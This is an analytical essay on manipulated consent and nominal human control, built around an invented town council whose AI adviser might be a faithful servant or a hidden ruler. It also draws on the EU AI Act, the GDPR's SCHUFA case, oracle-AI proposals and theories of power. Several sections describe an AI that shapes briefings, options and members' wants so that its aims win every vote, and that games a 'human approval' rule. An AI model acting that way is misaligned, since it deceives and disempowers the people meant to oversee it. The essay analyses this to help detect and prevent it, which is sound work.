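# Manipulated consent and nominal human control as hidden disempowerment

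## Having the final say and having control

Manipulated consent is agreement obtained through manipulation. People have nominal control when they have the right to decide something but little effect on the outcome. Both terms matter in AI safety because they describe how people could lose power over their affairs without losing any of their rights. They would go on voting and signing documents while an AI system shaped what they believed, what they wanted or which options they saw, and their decisions would follow the system's aims. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could weaken explicit forms of control, such as voting, across whole societies without a sudden takeover.

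People have always relied on advisers, though, and have mostly benefited. The hard part is saying when relying on one amounts to losing control.

### A council that always agrees

Suppose a town council has nine part-time members. They may propose or reject anything, and nobody bribes or threatens them. A year ago the town bought an AI adviser, which now writes the briefing for every item, chooses the two or three options that reach a vote, and answers the members' questions. Since then the council has voted on 140 of the adviser's recommendations and approved them all.

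The council is invented, but most of its parts exist. Fresnoland (2026), a news outlet in Fresno, California, obtained a city memo that projects spending about $25,000 over a year on Madison AI, software that drafts internal staff reports. The LPIP Hub's *AI in Local Government*, which draws on 101 published case studies, describes particularly strong emerging use of language models in British councils for note-taking, drafting and translation. Councils have good reasons to want such help. Nick Clark, writing for the New Zealand Initiative, examined how much less part-time councillors know than the full-time staff who brief them, and proposed AI tools to strengthen the councillors' own analysis. The invented case adds a single system that does all of the briefing, leaving councillors with nobody else to ask.

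Two very different advisers could have produced that voting record. One is an excellent servant. It works out what the members care about, studies each matter more closely than they have time to, and recommends what they would have chosen after a month with the files. The members approve every recommendation because they have little reason to reject good advice. The other is a hidden ruler. It uses its recommendations to pursue a result of its own, such as selling as much public land as possible, and writes each briefing so that the members will agree. If it does this well, they also approve all 140 recommendations.

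Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes the problem exact. The odds that the adviser is a servant, after someone reads the minutes, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

P(140 approvals | servant) ÷ P(140 approvals | ruler)

If each adviser would get everything through with a probability of about 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing from the minutes. A few rejections would not help much, because a ruler could include an occasional bad proposal for the members to reject. Interviews would not help much either, because in both stories the members would sincerely report that they read the briefing and agreed with it.

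A more useful test is what would have happened if the members had wanted something else. If the nine members had cared more about green space than about the town's income, the servant would have changed its recommendations and the land would have stayed public. The ruler would instead have changed the briefings, using new arguments and photographs, and the council would still have sold the land.

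### Authority, influence and disempowerment

*Formal authority* is the recognised right to make a decision, whoever or whatever shapes it. The council has full formal authority in both stories. A party's *effective influence* is how much an outcome would have differed if that party's aims had been different. How to measure it is a separate problem. The council has a lot of effective influence with the first adviser and very little with the second, at least over land. *Nominal control* is formal authority with little effective influence, and *disempowerment* is a loss of people's effective influence over outcomes that matter to them.

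*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI as able to set goals if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not it is conscious. Speaking of an AI system's "aims" therefore doesn't imply that it has feelings or a hidden personality. The paper also points out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, the adviser might have no aims for the land but work from a faulty database that lists an old wood as waste ground, so that members who love the wood vote to clear it. Neither their wishes nor anyone else's would have made a difference to the outcome.

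Delegation by itself is not disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe how many separately reasonable acts of delegation could add up until people kept formal authority but had lost effective influence. They insist, however, that people who delegate decisions may still keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the delegate, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. This gives the council a partial defence, because it can sack the adviser. But if the members' only source on the adviser's performance is the adviser, they may not learn when they ought to use that right, and it may be nominal too.

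Other writers define disempowerment differently. Kulveit and colleagues use it for an extreme condition, in which humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, apply the term to one person in one situation. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not match their values. In their example, which could come from the council's agenda, someone must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might instead press them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest they value. Or it might leave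 their beliefs and values alone but draft a public comment for them that fails to express their position.

This definition and the one based on effective influence usually lead to the same judgement, but not always. A councillor who sees the facts clearly, votes by her own values and loses every time to forces outside the chamber has little power as measured by effective influence. She is not situationally disempowered, however, because Sharma and colleagues do not consider whether people get the outcomes they want. They also do not count deference alone as disempowerment; it depends on how the deference affects the person's beliefs, judgements and actions.

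### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*Persuasion*, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour by communication, fair or unfair. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion and deception as a kind of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it forcibly narrows a person's choices. The example of the council's playing field will illustrate the differences.

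- Rational persuasion: the adviser shows the members that the field floods every winter and costs £40,000 a year to drain. They check the invoices and vote to sell.
- Manipulation: every sentence in the briefing is true. But the adviser has picked up that the members dread blame for accidents, so the briefing opens with a photograph of an injured child and leaves a petition from 900 residents to the last appendix.
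- Deception: the adviser reports that no residents objected.
- Coercion: the adviser will not run the town's payroll until the council votes to sell.

*Manipulation* is roughly influence that wrongfully interferes with a person's decision-making without force, but more exact definitions are disputed. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, compares it with rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and argues that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts often use the term for influence towards a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding, but acknowledges that this is difficult to separate from legitimate influence. Some researchers avoid the word. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which covers AI agents that influence one another, sorts influence only into persuasion, deception and coercion.

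Manipulation is the hardest of the four to catch in the council's case, so it would be a mistake to leave it out. The members would notice a threat to the payroll. A resident or a journalist could check a false statement about the petition, although *Inter-Agent Influence* adds that a capable deceiver works out what its target cannot verify. The manipulative briefing would pass any fact-check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, allows that even accurate information might manipulate through the choice of what to present. It also reports the common view that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, so the members' sincere agreement does not settle whether their consent is valid.

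Manipulated consent and nominal control can also occur separately. The members might have sold the field even if the adviser hadn't manipulated them, so the manipulation changed nothing. Or they might have stopped reading the briefings months ago, so that an adviser that never manipulated anyone now decides by default. A House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control over AI describes such a "passive" route, in which humans stop exercising appropriate oversight.

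### Why "keep humans in charge" is not enough

Some proposals for safe AI require only that the system leave people in charge, or not disempower them. They are appealing because nobody has to write down everything people value or settle what a good life is first. Politicians have used similar wording. The Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham called for nations to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

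The trouble starts when someone turns the principle into a rule that a machine can follow. An easy version to write is "take no action without a recorded human approval". Let x be a proposal, b the briefing that goes with it, and U(x) how far the proposal serves the system's aim, with a rejected proposal worth nothing. A system that obeys the rule and is otherwise free will look for the pair that makes this product largest:

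P(approve | x, b) × U(x)

The rule works well if b is a fixed, honest account of the proposal, as whoever wrote the rule probably assumed. The system can then only get approval for what the council would accept on the facts. But the system writes b, and if almost every x has some briefing that brings the chance of approval close to 1, the rule hardly restricts x at all. The system then chooses the outcomes without ever forging a signature or overriding a vote. This doesn't require malice. A search for the highest score will find persuasive briefings and efficient bus timetables for the same reason, because both help raise the score.

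Control over the options makes it even easier. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that authority lies in choosing the set of options, often before anyone makes a final decision. An adviser that gives the council the options "sell the field", "lease it to a developer" and "close the library to pay for drainage" barely needs to argue.

Better wording helps, up to a point. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) would have AI act solely as a support tool in high-risk work, with humans making the final decision. The council fully meets that condition, but it may well fail a further requirement in the paper, that human choices truly shape the outcome. Burnham's first guardrail also goes beyond a signature, requiring that AI do what we want and that we be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Yet an AI adviser can shape what the council members want,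 and it is also the one they would ask whether anything has gone wrong. Burnham's separate call for independent experts to check developers seems more promising, because it brings in information that does not pass through the adviser.

A ban on all influence would be too strict, because it would stop an adviser from briefing the council at all. Every briefing influences the council through what it puts first and what it leaves out. A workable rule therefore has to permit some influence and forbid the rest.

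### What people disagree about

People disagree about what control consists in. On one view, the council is in control because nothing happens without its vote and it could vote no tomorrow. On the rival view, control belongs to whoever's aims shape the outcome, and the vote is at best evidence that the council has it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) leans towards the rival view, holding that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI has made does not by itself establish control over the action it carries out. Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control often never define control. They define it as the ability to choose realistic goals and dependably reach them, provided that the goals are "not a foregone conclusion", which rules out goals that come about without any action, like the sunrise. The phrase extends naturally to choices like the council's,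 which are *foregone conclusions* if another party has settled the result in advance by shaping the chooser or the choice. Being predictable does not make a choice a foregone conclusion in this sense, since anyone could predict that the council will vote to mend a burst water main, and it is still the council's decision.

The other dispute is whether anyone can define manipulation without saying what is good for people. A *process definition* looks only at how the influence works. Akbulut and colleagues use one, and hold that manipulation wrongs its target even when the outcome does no harm. An *interest-based definition* refers to the person's good, true values or considered judgement. The choice matters for the minimal goal because, if a process definition works, engineers could test an adviser for manipulation without a theory of what the town ought to want. If it does not, the adviser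 needs some view of the members' real interests to distinguish manipulation from fair influence, and acting on such a view is what a hidden ruler does. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even if it means well.

How much these disputes matter depends on facts. If AI systems can barely shift a councillor's opinion, the two views of control will seldom disagree about a real council. Akbulut and colleagues, in experiments with 10,101 participants, found that a model could change beliefs and behaviour, but this is much weaker than securing 140 votes out of 140. It also matters whether people who sign off AI proposals consider them carefully or approve them automatically. Training could make things worse. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to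 disempower them, so training on approval may encourage such conversations. Reliance must be measured against a baseline, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes what the person could have attained with no adviser. By that standard, a good adviser can leave the council better off than it was alone. If some consent to AI proposals turns out to be defective, it is unclear how much of the problem could be fixed by the rules that medicine and law already apply to doubtful consent.

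## The view that people are in control as long as they make the decisions

The view that the town council is in control because it has the vote leads to a simple formal test. Under this test, people are in control if decisions take effect only with their approval and they have a recognised power to refuse. It doesn't matter who wrote the briefing or why, so the council passes whether its adviser is the servant or the hidden ruler.

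That looks like a good reason to throw the test out. But its defenders have serious arguments, and legislators have relied on it heavily.

### The case for the formal test

An auditor can apply the formal test using the council's minutes, which show who voted, and its rules of procedure, which show whether a vote against would have stopped the sale. No document shows whether the land would have stayed public if the members had cared more about green space. Defenders can also use the puzzle of the 140 approvals to support their view. If the same minutes fit both advisers, officials could enforce a rule against hidden rulers only on suspicion, and members who had made up their own minds would struggle to prove it.

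The auditor doesn't need an opinion about the playing field either. The members may disagree about how much income a town should give up for green space, and they vote to settle it. If the test were whether the decision served the town's real interests, the auditor would have to answer the question the members were voting on.

The test also keeps somebody answerable. If a councillor who approves a plan because of a slanted briefing has not really decided anything, it is hard to blame her for the result, and residents upset at losing their playing field have nobody to vote out. Courts generally hold adults to contracts they signed after a slick sales pitch, partly because people could otherwise escape any bargain by saying that someone talked them into it.

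The most serious argument against a stricter test is that somebody would have to judge which decisions were truly the council's own, and could then set aside the rest. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications for voters because they excluded people so poor that others thought they had no will of their own. He worried that such people would give up their votes under someone else's influence. Landlords did put pressure on tenants, but the remedy took the vote away from the tenants. An AI system that screened human decisions for signs of manipulation, and blocked those that failed, would have a similar power over everyone.

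Defenders of the formal test can accept that manipulation is harmful. They can compare it to a swindle, in which the seller wrongs the buyer but the buyer still controls her own money. On this view, the seller should be punished, but the buyer still made the purchase. This works well for an occasional swindle that somebody discovers, but it is less convincing if one seller has shaped everything the buyer bought for a year and she has never found out.

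### Human decisions in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

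The word "solely" introduces the formal test into Article 22. On a narrow reading, a bank could avoid the article by having a clerk confirm each refusal its computer produces.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the amendments would shift Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a compromise draft of April 2026, which kept the prohibition and would have made clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*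 reports that negotiations between the institutions still had to wait for the European Parliament to agree its own position, so the existing Article 22 remains the law.

The EU's AI Act says more about what the human needs. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

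- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The warning about automation bias applies particularly to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as the town's adviser does. But the Act probably wouldn't cover that adviser, because its Annex III doesn't list selling public land as a high-risk use.

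These duties do not apply yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but a 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Article 14 is mainly about what overseers are able to do, so a provider can comply even if the overseer never overrides anything. Experiments are needed to show whether overseers do so in practice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that the duty to make overseers aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a tired caseworker with 90 files to clear may accept a system's recommendation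 despite knowing about automation bias.

### The British pledge

Political promises are vaguer. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, called for humans always to keep control over AI systems. He was mainly concerned about AI that could build its successors without human direction. He also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. The Prime Minister's Office reported that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, will publish proposed international standards for discussion. The statement creates no legal duty and does not define control.

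The pledge could be hard to keep even in its narrowest sense. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The pledge's wording also leaves a gap, because an elected government could stay formally in charge and keep the power to switch off every AI system in the country while its ministers only ever chose what those systems had recommended. Chin and colleagues complain that writers on AI often discuss control of the AI itself and neglect control of what people care about, such as a reliable food supply.

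### An AI that only answers questions

AI safety researchers were discussing a technical version of the same idea before the EU passed either law. An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. It has no robot arms, bank account or internet connection, so it can affect the world only through a person who reads its answer and decides what to do. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines ways to control an oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

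The proposal assumes that listeners are free to ignore the oracle's answers. Formally they are, since an oracle can't vote or sign anything. But people mostly consult an oracle about things they can't work out for themselves, so they may be unable to tell a bad answer from a good one. Ignoring almost all of the answers would limit the harm the oracle can do, but would also leave little reason to build it. If people act on 99% of the answers, they may benefit enormously, but whatever determines the answers will also largely determine what they do.

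Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later tried to make an oracle safe without relying on its readers. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), they proposed rewarding it only when nobody reads its answer and an automatic process later scores that answer against what happened. The oracle then has nothing to gain from an answer that steers its readers, because the answers they read earn it no reward. This could work well for predicting next month's rainfall, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to sell the playing field, because no later event will reveal the correct answer.

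### When a credit score is the decision

EU law has already dealt with a decision-maker who mostly follows a machine. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay their loans. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, the lender turned her down. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

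SCHUFA's answer relies on the formal test alone. The Hesse data protection commissioner refused to order the company to do more. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's top court whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA, the credit agency, produced its scores automatically. For the effects, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that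 too low a score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". In such circumstances, Article 22 prohibits producing the score unless an exception applies.

The court also reasoned that if only the bank's final act counted, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22, although applications usually failed because of its score. OQ would also lose her right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

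Although a person had full authority to say yes or no, the court did not treat the bank's answer as the only decision. It had to look at how lenders used the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, notes that the result depended heavily on the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice. The case might come out differently if another lender showed that its staff often departed from the score. The court did not specify how often would be enough.

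The ruling does not adopt the rival view that control belongs to whoever's aims shape the outcome. A bank may follow the score closely because it wants borrowers who repay, and still have plenty of effective influence because it can change its cut-off or buy scores from someone else. The court was protecting OQ, who had no such influence over how SCHUFA scored her. Its reasoning would also treat the town's two possible advisers alike. If the council draws strongly on the recommendations, making a recommendation counts as deciding, whether the adviser serves the members or rules them.

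### Adding conditions to the formal test

Defenders of this view can best reply by accepting the lesson of SCHUFA and keeping the formal test, but counting a human decision only if the person had enough time and competence and a real power to refuse. The AI Act already takes this approach. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this requirement for police and border work.

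An auditor could check most of these conditions for the town council. If the council meets for three hours a month, it has 36 hours a year for 140 recommendations, or about 15 minutes each if the members discuss nothing else. The auditor can ask whether any member, or any engineer the council can call on, is able to check a drainage estimate. To assess the power to refuse, the auditor can look at what happens after the council votes against selling the field. The power is real if the field stays as it is, but much weaker if the adviser brings the sale back every month until it passes, or if the members cannot propose an alternative.

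The amended test keeps most of the original's appeal. It still needs no theory of what is good for the town. It also addresses the worry about overruling people, because a council that fails the test can get longer meetings or an independent engineer and still make the decision itself. No rule can make members use the time they have, and the thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary, but the law already manages with arbitrary thresholds such as the voting age.

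Manipulation is harder to deal with. Nine engineers with a week for each item and the freedom to refuse could still vote on a briefing that hides the residents' petition in the last appendix. Chin and colleagues divide a working control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Time, competence and a power to refuse mostly protect decision-making and intervention, but the council still learns about the world through its adviser. A defender of this view can also require that decision-makers have a source of information the adviser does not control. An auditor could check for that, but would then be examining how the members came to their view as well as whether they voted.

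## The view that control depends on whose aims shape the outcome

An auditor who asks how the councillors formed their view has partly adopted the rival account, in which control belongs to whoever's aims shape the outcome.

### Formal and real authority

A company's board, like the council, may approve whatever it is asked to. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how this happens. It distinguishes formal authority from *real authority*, which is effective control over decisions.

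In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project out of several that look identical at first. Both try to find out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project that is best for her. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. If neither succeeds, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with this probability:

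(1 − E) × e

As an invented example, suppose the councillors used to do much of their own research, so that E was 0.6, and the human clerk who briefed them had an e of 0.7. The clerk in effect decided with probability 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. The council then replaced the clerk with an AI adviser that finds out nearly everything, so e rose to 0.99. The councillors now read so little that E is 0.05, and the adviser decides with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The council's rules of procedure and formal authority have not changed.

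The members may still be acting sensibly. In the model, some projects would do the superior serious harm, so she would be foolish to pick one blind. But her interests overlap with the subordinate's. Aghion and Tirole use α for the share of her best possible gain that she can expect from his favourite project. If α is above zero, approving his recommendation is better for her on average than doing nothing. Leaving aside the cost of her own research, she can expect this share of the best possible gain:

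E + (1 − E) × e × α

If α is 1, replacing the clerk with the AI adviser raises the council's share from 88% to 99%, even though the council decides less. If α is 0.2 for both the clerk and the adviser, the share falls from 66% to 24%.

A careful council could drift into this position, because its members have less reason to read the files as their adviser gets better. A little more research helps the superior only when the subordinate would have found nothing or recommended something worse for her, so its benefit is proportional to 1 − αe. If α is 0.8, this figure is 0.44 with the clerk and about 0.21 with the AI adviser. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgent deadlines also shift real authority to subordinates.

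Formal authority can still be useful to a superior who knows nothing about the projects. If one of the serious projects would cost her money, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that he isn't proposing that one. This works only if he can show her evidence that she can verify once she sees it, such as a drainage invoice.

In the model, though, the superior's wishes stay fixed, and she knows how far the subordinate shares them. A hidden ruler is dangerous because it could change what the members want and would conceal how little it shared their aims.

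Real authority also differs from effective influence. The faithful servant may have real authority 94% of the time, yet the land stays public if the members want it to. α can be high either because the adviser adjusts to the members' aims or because it happens to share them. The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished power from luck, which is getting what you want without having to do anything. A council that wants a park is lucky if its adviser happens to prefer parks, but that luck ends if the members come to want a car park instead.

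### A two-way test

A two-part test can separate these cases, though it is only an illustration and nobody could run it exactly on a real council. The first part is the earlier question of what would have happened if the members had wanted something else. We imagine that they had different aims before the adviser started briefing them, keep everything else the same, and see whether the outcome changes. In the second part, we restore the members' aims, change what the adviser prefers for the land, and see whether the outcome changes.

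Suppose the members mainly want income for the town, and the council sells the playing field with a probability of 0.95 under either adviser. If the members had mainly wanted green space, the probability would fall to 0.05 with the servant but only to 0.90 with the ruler. So the members' aims make a difference of 0.90 with the servant and 0.05 with the ruler. If the ruler had preferred to keep land public, the field would probably have stayed public. The servant doesn't act on any preference it may have about land.

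| Adviser | If the members' earlier aims change | If the adviser's preference about land changes |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful servant | Outcome changes | Outcome stays the same |
| Hidden ruler | Outcome stays the same | Outcome changes |
| Adviser that shares the members' tastes by luck | Outcome stays the same | Outcome changes |
| Adviser with no aims and a faulty database | Outcome stays the same | There is no preference to change |
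| Adviser that argues for its own view and sometimes loses | Outcome may change | Outcome may change |

The servant and the ruler have the same record of 140 approvals, but they get opposite results under this view. The last row describes many human advisers, who share influence with the people they advise.

The change to the adviser's preference has to be limited. If someone altered the adviser so much that it stopped serving the council, it would become a hidden ruler and the outcome would change. The council's control therefore depends on the adviser staying loyal.

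The test can also miss influence when two parties push for the same outcome. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, describes cases in which either of two parties would have been enough to change what a third did. He argues that both exercised power, although neither made a difference to the result. Suppose a developer's AI system also lobbies the councillors, and would have won the sale by itself. Changing only the adviser's preference would not change the result, so the adviser would appear to have had no influence. An investigator would have to change both systems' preferences together. This could easily matter in practice, because several advisers built on the same AI model might share the same aims.

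### What makes a choice a foregone conclusion

An observer could learn to predict all 140 votes under either adviser. Under the servant, she would have to find out what the members want, whereas under the ruler she could ignore them and find out what the ruler wants.

A choice is a foregone conclusion if its result depends on another party's aims and would stay the same if the chooser's own aims changed. A council's vote to repair a burst water main is not a foregone conclusion in this sense when the council has a faithful adviser, even though councillors with almost any aims would approve the repair. A council that wanted the town to go without water would vote against it, and the adviser would not persuade it otherwise. But if a hidden ruler wanted the main repaired, even that council would approve the repair.

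People can also welcome an outcome that was settled in advance, as when the adviser happens to favor parks and the members are delighted that the field will become one.

Few real cases will be this clear. An adviser that gets its way 60% of the time has influence but doesn't determine the outcome. It might be able to get a playing field sold but not a school closed, because angry parents would fill the council chamber. Chin and colleagues argue that control exists at different levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. The council might have no real control over land sales but still decide whether to keep the adviser. If the adviser can determine the outcome of that vote too, the loss is much more serious.

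### Power that prevents disagreement

Political scientists argued about a similar problem in American cities. Robert Dahl studied New Haven in the 1950s by recording who got their proposals adopted and who blocked other people's. The same count would credit the town's adviser with 140 successes whether it served the town or ruled it. But Dahl and his colleagues also thought that only open disagreement gave a proper test of who had power, and there is none in the council's minutes.

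Lukes calls this the one-dimensional view of power. The two-dimensional view, which he takes from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, adds the power to keep issues off the agenda, so that people with grievances never get a hearing. Lukes's own three-dimensional view adds the power to shape what people believe and want, so that they have no grievances. He suggests that giving others the desires you want them to have is "the supreme exercise of power." He argues that anyone who takes the absence of complaints as proof of real agreement has ruled out manipulated agreement by definition.

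This could become an excuse for seeing hidden power everywhere. Lukes accepts that anyone who alleges it has to show what people would otherwise have thought or done, and how the powerful party prevented it. His main example is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, waited until 1962. US Steel hardly had to do anything, and its executives would agree with campaigners that the pollution was terrible but take no position. Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

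The comparison with East Chicago makes it plausible that Gary's residents would have acted sooner without US Steel. Researchers could compare similar towns with different AI advisers in the same way. But land sales would be harder to judge. Lukes could assume that people would rather not be poisoned, at least if they could have clean air without losing their jobs, but reasonable councillors disagree about how much a playing field is worth.

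Lukes also suggests watching how people behave when power over them weakens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. The council could suspend its adviser for six months and see whether the members still voted to sell land. If the sales suddenly stopped, that would be good evidence that the adviser had been steering the council, as long as the members still had reliable information. Continued sales would be weaker evidence that it had not, because the adviser might already have changed what the members wanted.

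Lukes's view differs from the one based on effective influence because it relies on people's interests. He originally defined power over people as affecting them in ways contrary to their interests. He later called this a mistake, because someone can also be powerful by advancing other people's interests, but he still uses interests to identify domination. The two-way test requires knowing only the parties' aims, which makes it easier to apply, but it may be less neutral than it looks. *Power and Luck* (2012) argues that every conception of power depends on a moral and political viewpoint, including those offered as purely analytic. The two-way test also depends on such a judgement, because somebody has to decide which of the members' aims count as their own.

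### Meaningful human control

People who debate autonomous weapons have faced the same problem as the council's auditor. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on has the final say over a weapon, but nobody would say he controls what it attacks. In 2018, the philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who designed or operates the system and who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

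Tracking is close to the first half of the two-way test, because a system that responds to people's reasons will act differently when those reasons change. The faithful servant meets this condition, but the hidden ruler does not. Whether a system meets it depends on whose reasons are relevant. If the company that sells the adviser designed it to favour land sales, the adviser responds very well to the company's reasons and badly to the council's. Tracing deals with the worry that nobody will be answerable. A councillor's signature does not satisfy it if she has no idea how the adviser works.

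Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar concern to whole countries. People influence their governments by voting and because governments need their taxes, work and willingness to serve as soldiers or police. If AI systems supplied most of these, elections could continue while governments had less reason to respond to citizens. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even how to interpret existing law. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible result in which people are nominally sovereign and vote for what they prefer, but the important decisions no longer depend on citizens or even politicians. Voters' aims could stop making a difference without any AI system planning it, because each government and company had good reasons to rely on AI.

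### Objections about upbringing, teachers and friends

Every choice has causes outside the person who makes it. The councillors may love green space because of childhood walks, local newspapers and several hot summers. If outside causes were enough to remove control, nobody would ever have had control. Philosophers who write about free will raise a version of this objection that is harder to answer, in which manipulation looks no different from ordinary causes.

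Defenders of the view can reply that it matters how the outside cause responds when the chooser changes. If the members stop caring about the field, the weather won't change in response, but a hidden ruler will adjust its briefings until it gets the sale it wants. The result under a hidden ruler therefore stays the same even when what the members want changes.

Culture is a harder case than the weather because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, it shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. They say one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare, but this requires the judgements about what is good for people that the two-way test was supposed to avoid.

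A related problem is when to measure the members' aims. The test uses the aims they had before the adviser arrived. Suppose they have since learned from honest briefings that the field floods every winter, and now care less about keeping it. The test would count this learning as a loss of control. Using their present aims would avoid that, but a hidden ruler could then pass the test if it had spent the year changing what they wanted. The test could instead ask what the members would have wanted if they had received accurate information from elsewhere. Somebody would then have to decide which information matters, which involves a judgement about the members' considered views.

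Teachers and friends also shape people, often more deeply than a briefing could. A good history teacher may influence how her pupils vote for life. But many of them would still vote as they do if she had supported another party, because she taught them to check sources, including her. Other teachers, and most parents, do pass on their own convictions. The view implies that they have effective influence over children, which seems right. Influence isn't always wrongful, and children usually meet other adults with different convictions. Friends change each other's minds, so neither settles what the other will think. The council is in a worse position if it has only one adviser, whose aims never change in response to the members.

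### Power that nobody uses

The faithful servant could mislead the council at any time but never does. On the view based on effective influence, the council is in control because its aims shape the outcome.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's work suggests a different answer. He understands freedom as non-domination, an idea he traces to ancient Rome. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes a free person as someone who can make a standard range of choices as they wish, protected by law and regardless of what others want. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he described the Romans' example of a slave whose master is so kindly and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does almost anything he likes but is still unfree, because he has a master. By the same reasoning, a council whose loyal adviser could steer it at any time would be dominated.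 This sense of domination is broader than the one Chin and colleagues report from Bales (2024), in which AI systems dominate people by actively exercising power over them.

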